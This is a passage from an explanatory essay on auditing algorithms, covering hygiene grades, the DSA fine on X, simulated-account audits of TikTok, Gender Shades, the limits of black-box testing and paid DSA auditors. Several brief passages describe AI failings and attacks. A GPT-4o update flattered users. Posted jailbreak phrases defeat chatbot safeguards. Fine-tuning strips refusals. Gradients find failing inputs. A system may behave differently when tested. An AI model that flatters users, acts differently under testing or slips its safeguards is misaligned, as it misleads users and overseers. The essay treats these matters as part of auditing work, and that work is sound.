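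Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with a large A, B or C from their latest inspection. Diners see the card while deciding where to eat, and they can easily understand it and choose a competitor. Owners notice when they lose customers, know what the inspector objected to and can fix it.

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose after restaurant hygiene grade cards appeared, and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also found a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in admissions with better data. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the cards were introduced, and that illness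 then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The fall in admissions is therefore not sound evidence that the cards improved health. Owners may have responded to the grades without preventing much illness, in which case better published scores would not be enough to show that a disclosure law had worked.

The grades still avoid several of the problems with Local Law 144. An inspector visits every restaurant, so owners cannot decide that the rules do not apply to them. The inspector also assigns the grade. A missing grade card is a reason for suspicion, whereas there are many possible explanations for a missing bias audit. Diners can also choose another restaurant much more easily than an unemployed person can turn down a job.

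### The fine on X

People who cannot opt out need someone else to act on the information. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Two of the three breaches concerned transparency. The Act requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of the adverts they show. The Commission found that X's archive was slow to use and left out important information, including what an advert was about and who had paid for it. The Act also entitles qualified researchers to publicly available data, but X's terms prohibited them from collecting it independently. The third breach was X's sale of blue ticks without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, which the Commission considered deceptive.

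Researchers use the archive and the data to look for fraud and political manipulation, so X was obstructing the kind of critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman describe. The Commission could test the archive itself and read X's terms, so it did not need ordinary users to notice the obstruction. The Commission also decides whether the duties cover X, so X could not exempt itself. The Act's maximum fine is far higher than New York's $1,500 a day, which gives a company more reason to comply.

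Even so, enforcement was slow. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, and researchers lacked proper access while it continued. The fine did not give them any data either. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for repairing the archive and opening up access, and could impose further penalties if X did not comply.

New York could borrow from both the restaurant grades and the Digital Services Act. It could require every job advert to state whether the employer uses an automated tool, which would make it illegal for employers that use one to stay silent. A single public website could hold all the audits, so that applicants would not have to search 40 others, and city inspectors could visit employers that claim to use no tool. Many applicants would still need the job too badly to refuse it over a poor audit result. The city would therefore also have to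 decide how much bias to tolerate, a decision Local Law 144 leaves to the applicant.

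## Can auditors test a system that nobody fully understands?

City inspectors could test a New York employer's hiring tool without knowing how it scores people. They could submit the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores. If the tool always gives identical CVs the same score, any difference must come from the name. This is a behavioural audit, which judges a system by what it does. It requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs without seeing the code, parameters or data.

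Social scientists used this method on people long before anyone used it on software. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to government economists who investigated racial discrimination in American housing in the 1970s. Researchers later sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. They only had to check whether the two applicants got different responses, without finding out what an employer was thinking.

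Sandvig and colleagues also describe an early software case, American Airlines' SABRE reservation system, which showed travel agents flights from many airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the list, so they arranged the list to favour American's own. Agents and competitors saw that the first flight was often an American one that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. In 1984, after investigations, regulators made the owners of such systems tell anyone who asked how they ranked flights and how much weight they gave each criterion. People had therefore discovered the bias from the results before the owners had to disclose their criteria.

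### Five designs for an audit

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit an online platform. One is a code audit, in which the auditor obtains the program and reads it. This can reveal a written rule, such as the bonus for subscribers' posts in Twitter's 2023 code, but it is likely to miss discrimination that appears only when the program processes particular data. When Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, and some ran data through it to try to settle the disagreement.

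Auditors can ask users what they saw, or ask them to share their search results. This captures real people's experience without disturbing the platform. But if poorer users report worse results, auditors may not be able to tell whether the cause is the algorithm or what those users searched for. People also misremember, and they may not want to discuss their health or money with a researcher. Software that records what appears on their screens solves the memory problem but not the others.

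A third design is scraping, in which a program requests many web pages. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 film categories on Netflix by working through its web addresses. Scraping suits publicly available information but is less useful for a personalised feed, because the program does not behave like a user.

To study personalisation, auditors can create simulated accounts, often called sock puppets, and control everything they do. If two accounts differ only in their viewing history, a consistent difference in their feeds probably comes from that history. Auditors can also use these accounts to pose as people who are poor or have HIV, so no real person has to reveal such details. However, platforms try to detect and block simulated accounts, and Sandvig and colleagues feared in 2014 that US computer-crime law would make the method unworkable in many important cases.

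They therefore preferred recruiting people to carry out set tasks on the platform, which they thought was less likely to break the law. Volunteers had done something similar on BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel company Priceline reported their hotel bids and whether they succeeded. By pooling this information, they came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. But recruiting enough people can be expensive, and the results may still not explain why the platform behaves as it does.

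Whichever design they use, auditors need a question they can test. The DSA requires large platforms to consider risks to mental well-being, which is too vague to measure. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, suggest turning such a risk into a scenario that specifies who might be harmed, how, and by which part of the platform. For example, an auditor might test whether a video feed shows too much material about self-harm to a young adult in a personal crisis. Specifying the part matters because an audit of one may reveal little about the others. YouTube, for instance, has separate systems for its homepage, search results, autoplay and short videos.

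### Testing TikTok during an election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated accounts to test whether TikTok's "For You" feed treated Democrats and Republicans alike. A preprint by the same team, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the method in more detail.

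Each week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each state had three Democratic and three Republican accounts, and Georgia also had three neutral ones. On the first day, the team trained each partisan account by having it watch up to 400 videos from channels aligned with its party. The neutral accounts skipped this stage. For the next six days, every account scrolled through the feed, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid TikTok's bot detection. The team then reset the phones. *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the accounts watched each training video for a minute and each recommended video for ten seconds.

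Over 27 weeks the team attempted 567 runs and kept 323, after TikTok shut down some accounts as bots and others lost their internet connection. The remaining accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. Transcripts were available for about 23 per cent of the distinct videos. The team used votes from three language models to label whether each of these videos was political and which party it supported or attacked, and people checked a sample of the labels.

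*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more material from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts. Likes, comments, shares and follower numbers did not explain the gap in any of the 48 statistical models tested.

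One strength of the study is its large number of accounts. Mosnar and colleagues found that even accounts that behave identically on TikTok receive very different feeds, so comparing one Democratic account with one Republican account would have shown very little. But the accounts were all new, and people who have used TikTok for years may get different recommendations. The training videos were not perfectly matched either, because the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to politicians. The team cannot tell whether TikTok intended the imbalance in recommendations or whether its system was responding to the videos people had made.

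Audits that use simulated accounts can also miss differences that real users would experience. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports a pilot in which TikTok did not noticeably adapt its recommendations to the accounts' politics after they passively watched many partisan videos. The researchers had to change how they trained the accounts. If they had stopped at the pilot, they might have concluded that TikTok did not personalise political content. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising TikTok shows to minors, gave each simulated user a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several.

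In *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (2016), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that providers have an ethical duty to let people know how personalisation shapes political debate, and he proposes auditing as a way to fulfil it. Users rarely notice when a feed fails, because they do not know what else they might have seen. Auditors have the same problem because, as Mittelstadt points out, nobody can call a selection biased without some knowledge of the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues could adjust for how popular the videos were, but they did not have a list of everything TikTok could have recommended.

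Mittelstadt also thought that auditing would be infeasible unless providers cooperated or the law compelled them. The TikTok study shows that outsiders can achieve a good deal without either. But TikTok increased its bot detection after 11 November 2024, and the team had to abandon its plan to continue until after the presidential inauguration.

### Gender Shades

The best-known behavioural audit of AI, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one and 86.2 per cent in the other had lighter skin, so a product could do well on these tests while often failing on darker faces. They therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European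 countries, classified them by skin type, and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the software without knowing how it worked because they had a better set of photographs and thought to look at sex and skin type together.

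All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, although their overall error rates were only 8.7 and 6.6 per cent.

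This contrast suggests that being named in public prompted the three companies to act, though five companies are too few to prove it. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so their products may have improved for everyone or mainly for faces like those in the test. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature. Error rates could not have shown whether that decision was right. The audits' figures describe products from 2017 and 2018, so they don't show how well face analysis works today.

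### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Gender Shades found failures that were common in one group. A rare failure is much harder to rule out. Suppose an auditor gives a system 3,000 independent tests, chosen at random from the inputs it normally receives, and it passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>

If a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. An auditor who runs 3,000 such tests and finds no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, when no test fails, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

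A rate just below 1 in 1,000 may sound reassuring, but a system that makes 10 million decisions a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times daily. The auditor would need far more tests to exclude that:

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures a day in 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
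| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A system can pass or fail on the same test results, depending on who has to prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a system is safe until an auditor finds a failure, 300 clean tests are enough for it to pass. They are far too few if the company must show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

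The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the system might handle every version of a question the same way. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests would give no more information than 30 tests, which would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. Small groups raise a similar problem. If only 60 of the 3,000 tests concerned women over 70, the system could still be failing 1 in 20 of them.

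Even a large and well-chosen sample covers only the version and the kinds of input the auditor tested. OpenAI's tests of the old GPT-4o could not have revealed that the April 2025 update would flatter people. A random sample also does not represent someone who is trying to make the system fail. A phrase that defeats a chatbot's safeguards might never appear in a million ordinary conversations, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day.

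### Access beyond inputs and outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's parameters and activations and train it further. There are many intermediate forms, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. The paper adds a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, the developer's own test results and other information about how the developer built and uses the system. Help from the developer's staff can also save auditors weeks of work.

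Their case rests partly on the problem in the table, that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee how a system will behave on all the others without further assumptions. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how a small change in each part of an input would alter the output, and use these values, called gradients, to find an input that makes the model fail. A black-box auditor has to guess, or estimate the gradients by sending a great many queries.

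Auditors who can retrain a model can also look for abilities it does not normally display. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a small number of examples almost entirely removed the refusals. Retraining might therefore reveal that a model can still help with dangerous requests, even if it refused all of them when an auditor only asked questions.

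Internal evidence can sometimes support a broader conclusion than outputs alone. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservatives or liberals. With black-box access, she can at most report that she found no difference in the answers she compared. White-box access also lets her check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's activations. If they cannot, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot will not adapt its answers this way in conversations she has not tested.

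Some failures are easier to find in a company's records than in its model. Cen and Alur describe how, in about 2017, Facebook's ranking formula began to count an emoji reaction five times as much as a like. The company's own data scientists found that posts which attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula and the internal research could have questioned the weight years earlier.

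Cen and Alur nevertheless consider black-box access the minimum auditors need. Models built from the same training data or the same design can behave differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model. She can also reuse a black-box test after the developer redesigns the system. Cen and Alur overstate their case when they say that the results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, because a system may behave differently when tested. But they agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not always enough, and add that it cannot reveal what the developers intended.

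White-box access does not give auditors a complete understanding either. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to analyse large models thoroughly, and interpretability tools can still produce convincing but misleading explanations. An auditor who finds something inside a model should therefore test whether the model behaves as the finding predicts.

Developers worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model's parameters, or having them work in secure rooms on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Unless the law requires access, developers have strong incentives to limit it, including in the outside reviews that some AI companies have invited.

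### Researchers' rights under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA, a European law, gives some researchers access to data that platforms might otherwise refuse to share. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that an independent researcher at a research organisation can apply for data for a specific project on the risks that very large platforms create. If the national regulator approves the researcher and the project, it sends the platform a request, and the platform must provide the data or an effective alternative. Terzis and colleagues think it is less clear whether researchers can also access a platform's infrastructure, which they might need to test a ranking system directly.

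A researcher could use this right to ask TikTok for some of the information that simulated accounts cannot provide, such as which political videos were available to recommend and what long-standing users received. But the research must concern risks in the EU, so a study of an American election would not qualify.

Researchers have been able to apply for such non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. They already had a separate right to publicly available data, and early enforcement focused on that right. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. It fined X that December, partly for obstructing researchers.

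Researchers who do get data still need to check it. Instagram's two official counts of closed accounts differed by millions, and a platform's data for researchers could be incomplete too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes a test in which simulated accounts scroll through TikTok and Instagram and record every post they receive, so that researchers can compare these posts with what the platforms' research tools return. Black-box tests are therefore useful even when auditors have a legal right to see more.

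### Where testing can replace understanding

Testing is a good substitute for understanding when the question is narrow and failures are fairly common. An auditor can establish that a product misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women, or that a bank's network refuses women more often than men with the same finances, even if nobody can explain either system. That may be all a regulator needs to demand a correction, and repeating the test will show whether it worked.

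Testing is a poor substitute for understanding when a single failure would be a disaster. If a chatbot must never help anyone make a nerve agent, even 3 million clean tests would not rule out ten failures in 10 million requests, and people who want that help will search for requests that work. Developers who cannot rule out such failures by testing also need safeguards outside the model, such as filters and limits on who may use it.

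Auditors also need information that they cannot get by testing. They need to know which version of the system they tested, when the operator changes it, and whether the operator is running experiments. If TikTok withholds a safeguard from a control group, for example, a simulated account may land in that group without the auditor knowing. Auditors also need to know what people use the system for, because asking 3,000 questions about recipes tells them little about a chatbot that people consult about their medicines. Knowing which failures the operator has already found would help them look for others.

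To check for discrimination, auditors need to know which groups the affected people belong to. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules for hiring audits forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex. Auditors must leave applicants who have not stated this information out of the comparison, so even a large employer may have too few usable records for a reliable result.

Operators could give auditors most of this information without publishing their code or parameters. In return, auditors should state in every audit what access they had and which methods they used, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because a report of no failures means much less if the auditors could only send the system questions.

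## Do audits work when the company hires the auditor?

Even an auditor with all the access she needs may hesitate to criticise a system if its owner pays her and can replace her next year. Auditors of the largest online platforms are in this position. Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these platforms to pay an independent firm to audit its compliance with the Act at least once a year, and to publish the report. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024. ChatGPT will have to commission audits too, now that the Commission has added it to the list of the largest services.

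### The rules for auditors

The Act tries to protect auditors' independence, as Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. A firm cannot audit a platform if it sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, documents, algorithms and offices. But the platform chooses the firm and can switch to another after one year.

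For each duty in the Act, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" (the platform complies but should improve something) or "negative". An auditor who lacks the evidence to decide issues a disclaimer of opinion and explains why. After anything less than a fully positive audit, the platform has a month to report in writing how it will follow the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and propose another way to comply.

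A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor judges 80 duties, and each independently has a 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of having no negative conclusions is 0.94<sup>80</sup>, or less than 1 per cent. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, as the first two rounds confirmed. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 84 per cent of overall opinions were negative in 2024, compared with 11 per cent of conclusions on individual duties. In 2025 the figures were 83 and 6 per cent. KPMG, an accounting firm, carried out some of the audits.

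### An accounting standard for a changing feed

Seventeen of the first 19 audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to check non-financial information. Auditors inspect records, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods suit a rule such as requiring two signatures on large payments, which will probably keep working unless someone changes it. Solarova and colleagues argue that a feed is different because it keeps learning from new data and its engineers keep experimenting with it.

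They compared four first-round reports on three duties. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
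| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
| Do not target adverts using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made whoever controlled the data responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

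The auditors turned the same legal duty into different tests, so their conclusions do not show which platform complied best. Some of the tests were also easy to pass without complying. For example, an advertiser who cannot use the word "diabetes" might still reach diabetics by targeting people who watch videos about glucose monitors. Solarova and colleagues noticed that KPMG, which admitted the limits of its evidence on TikTok's feed, reached a less favourable conclusion than EY, whose evidence was not clearly better. But they could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough work.

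The lawyer Daniel Holznagel thinks the auditors' tests were weak because the auditors had not decided what the law requires. He points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta excluded "opinions of legal interpretation" and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on the feed without profiling after they had chosen it. EY's auditors checked that the option existed but did not ask whether the Digital Services Act requires the choice to last, and their reports did not mention the problem.

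### Opinions the auditors withheld

The duties to assess and reduce risks to society, in Articles 34 and 35, leave even more to judgement. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Most opinions on the risk duties were positive or positive with comments, but the auditors had mainly checked paperwork. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

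EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. Nobody outside X could establish that much from the code X published. But EY gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. A platform with a harmful feed could therefore pass this check if it described the feed accurately.

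The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main risk duties because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which all three audit firms belong. For this reason, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties. KPMG did not judge whether TikTok dealt adequately with risks such as the "rabbit holes" that the Commission later described.

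The auditors explained that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets them skip a duty for that reason. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY could have given an opinion on the evidence it had. Independent scrutiny is also most useful where a regulator already suspects a breach.

### How X changed its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, judged whether X met its risk duties even though the Commission had been investigating the matter since December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on those duties. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) reproduces FTI's finding that it had seen no evidence that X assessed its risks "in a robust and effective way", and its recommendation that X fully assess each recommender system. X's only measure of whether its safeguards worked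 was how much forbidden material users reported after its own systems had missed it, a number that would also fall if users stopped reporting posts.

X accepted some of FTI's criticisms. It fixed a faulty contact page and promised to add missing information about users' complaints to its next transparency report. But it refused to act on the findings about its risk assessment until the Commission had reached a decision, and wrote "Not applicable" in the space on the form for what it would do instead.

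For the next audit, X hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements. BDO gave no opinion on ten that were under investigation, including the two risk duties that FTI had found X to be breaching. For another 14, X stated that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. One of these was the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. According to X, no such case had arisen in ten months. The other 51 conclusions were all positive or positive with comments. BDO's overall opinion was negative, but only because of the ten requirements it had not judged.

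Albert suggests that X picked an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions. The order of events fits this but does not prove X's motive. FTI's report was not reliable on everything either. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had preliminarily found the opposite. The Commission later fined X partly over that access. X may also have complied less than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges. If so, FTI's negative conclusions do not show that it was a tougher auditor.

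### Mistakes that paid auditors reported

Zornetta's study of all 19 first-round reports suggests that some auditors will criticise a paying client. Deloitte found Booking.com non-compliant on 17 requirements, and Booking.com kept Deloitte for the following year.

Auditors were particularly useful when they had a figure to check. To verify a platform's transparency report, most read internal documents, interviewed staff and compared a sample of the published numbers with the company's records. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to the company's internal data and got different results from the published ones. It also found that Booking.com had misreported the number of government orders it received about illegal or unsafe products. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems that produced its figures, so Deloitte could not reach a conclusion about those figures. Twelve of the 19 services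 fully met the basic duty to report on how they moderate content.

No outsider could have made these checks. Sekwenz and colleagues could show that Instagram's two public counts of closed accounts disagreed, but they had no internal records to tell them which was right. EY, which was auditing Instagram at the time, could have investigated. But it gave no opinion on whether Instagram properly sent its decisions to the EU database, because the Commission was investigating that question. Few auditors of other platforms systematically compared the reports with the database.

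### Why auditors are cautious

When the Commission consulted the large accounting firms in 2023, before the audits began, they asked for clearer rules. They warned that letting each auditor define its own criteria would make the results hard to compare and might threaten auditors' independence. The Commission chose not to set common definitions or methods, because it wanted to leave room for good practice to develop. It also required "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. An auditor must be confident that a platform complies, which is harder than reporting finding no evidence of a breach. Auditors have decades of experience in judging whether accounts are accurate, but there is no agreed measure of whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate.

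Auditors also worry that someone may sue them or complain to their professional body if they approve a platform's safeguards and the Commission then finds the safeguards unlawful. BDO states in its report that it accepts no responsibility for its work to anyone except X, unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

These are good reasons for an auditor to hesitate before declaring that a platform has dealt with a risk to democracy, but weaker reasons for not testing whether a setting lasts, since that test takes a phone and a few days. FTI also showed that an auditor can report the evidence it has seen while an investigation continues.

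### Can the first audits serve as a baseline?

Defenders of the audits say that the first reports at least provide a starting point for measuring progress. The reports made public some of the platforms' own standards. Facebook, for example, interprets handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. After seven violations in a year, it considers a user to be frequently posting illegal material and blocks the account in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel was able to criticize this policy as surprisingly lenient only because the audit disclosed it.

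A baseline also lets people compare one year with the next. KPMG reports that between 13 and 25 per cent of auditors' conclusions on recommender systems were negative in 2024, depending on the rule, and none were in 2025. These rules cover whether a platform explains its feed and offers one without profiling, not whether the feed is harmful. On the duty to reduce risks, 30 per cent of conclusions in 2025 were positive, 43 per cent were positive with comments and 9 per cent were negative. Auditors reached no conclusion in the remaining cases.

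Better results may mean that platforms improved or that auditors changed what they judged. X went from several negative conclusions to none partly because BDO did not assess the duties where FTI had found the most serious problems. Wikipedia, which kept the same auditor, went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform. Part of this increase may come from KPMG's method of counting, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article. The group of platforms also changed. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the second round covered 23 services, including four newcomers, while Temu and XNXX had not published their reports.

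### The 2026 round

Some of the 2026 reports are still missing, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In those already published, most companies compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a more specific standard than the Act's requirement for "appropriate and proportionate" measures. For instance, under the guidelines, just asking users for their age is no longer enough.

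Pornhub again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Unlike X, Pornhub kept an auditor that criticised it, but it did not act on the criticism, and an auditor has no power to make it do so.

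### Proposals for better audits

Common measures would deal with the firms' main complaint. The Commission could specify, for example, that auditors must test whether a user's choice of feed still applies after a week and how much it changes what she sees. Auditors could then compare platforms, and companies could not define success for themselves. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might not suit every platform or keep up with changes in algorithms. Companies might also improve only what the auditors measure. Fixed measures are therefore better as a minimum, with auditors free to investigate further.

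If a regulator appointed the auditors, X could not have replaced FTI. The platforms could still pay for the audits through a fee to the regulator. Restaurants in Los Angeles do not choose their hygiene inspectors, and the grades would be less credible if they did. But the regulator would have to choose from the same small group of qualified firms and still tell them what to test. Zornetta cites researchers who want a verification body outside the regulators, because access to platforms' data would give a regulator considerable power. An independent public body could appoint the auditors instead, though it would need staff who understand recommender systems.

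Requiring platforms to rotate auditors is less promising. The Act's ten-year limit will not force any platform to change firms until the 2030s. A shorter limit would stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients, but it would also give platforms more opportunities to pick a lenient firm. X could have presented its move from FTI to BDO as rotation. A fixed term of perhaps three years would better protect a firm that criticizes the platform, provided the platform could not dismiss it during that term without the Commission's consent.

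Solarova and colleagues mainly want more behavioural testing with simulated users. In their example, auditors create accounts for simulated users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same range of interests, and run them on a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditors then count the adverts that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these adverts than the adults' accounts, the auditors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

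This test could give the wrong answer in either direction. The two groups might see similar numbers because the platform personalises adverts for neither, or because the auditor used too few accounts to detect a difference. And a platform that profiled minors half as often as adults would pass, although the Act bans the practice when the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Comparing minors with each other would be better. If 15-year-olds who watch gaming videos see more gaming adverts than 15-year-olds who watch beauty videos, the platform may be profiling them. The auditor would then have to rule out adverts that only match the video on the screen, which she could do by examining the platform's records.

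Hired auditors can see those records, while outside researchers usually cannot. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose using simulated accounts alongside ordinary audits. Tests with simulated accounts are expensive to build and hard to repeat, and they reveal nothing about a company's internal procedures. Holznagel points out that auditors can already use them under existing rules, which allow tests at any time and require them when an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance.

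The Commission could also tell auditors to stop skipping duties that are under investigation. According to Albert, it had not formally addressed the practice as of December 2025. The Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* names several provisions the evaluation will examine, but audits are not among them.

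## How much can users control the algorithms that affect them?

A TikTok viewer who is tired of diet videos can press "not interested" without waiting for an auditor or a regulator. If the button works, she doesn't need to know how the algorithm ranks videos. Similarly, drivers steer by watching where the car is going and correcting it, though few could explain how the engine works.

User control means settings or tools that let the people affected by an algorithm change, replace or switch it off. It could succeed where disclosure fails, because they can act without understanding the system. A control can also keep working after repeated retraining has made a description of the model out of date. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, adds that control lets people correct a system whose goals differ from their own, such as a feed that maximises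 attention when they want news.

Users can steer an algorithm by its results only if the controls change those results and users can see the change. They still need some information, such as whether "not interested" applies to one video or to the whole subject. In *Show me the algorithm*, Stray describes transparency as disclosure for a specific purpose and lists control as one such purpose.

### From a button to a rival feed

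Feedback buttons let people react to one item at a time, while settings apply in advance. TikTok, for example, lets users filter out keywords and manage topics. A prototype from the researcher Matteo Fabbri goes further, with sliders for topics and for the diversity of recommendations. It also lets users set how many videos each of two algorithms supplies.

A feed without profiling doesn't use what the platform has inferred about a person's tastes. It might show the latest posts from accounts she follows, or whatever is popular in her country. The first option suits X better than YouTube, where, as Stray notes, the system could recommend any video at any time.

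People could also choose someone other than the platform to filter their feed. In 2020 a group at Stanford University that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", software from independent companies that would sit between a platform and its users. Facebook would still store everyone's posts, but a user could ask a newspaper, a university or a church to rank or label them. Fukuyama thought a few companies had too much power over political debate, and he wanted to divide that power without letting governments decide what people see.

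Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already works partly like this, because people outside the company can build feeds for it. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. When a user opens it, Bluesky sends their identifier to the feed's own server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Users can pin it beside their other feeds.

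Whoever runs such a feed can therefore learn who opens it and when. Paper Skygest's researchers show users a notice about data collection on their first five visits, but another operator might be less careful. The problem would be worse on Facebook, where many posts are private. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who is sympathetic to middleware, points out that a middleware provider might need to read posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to it. She also asks how providers would make money.

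### Do the buttons work?

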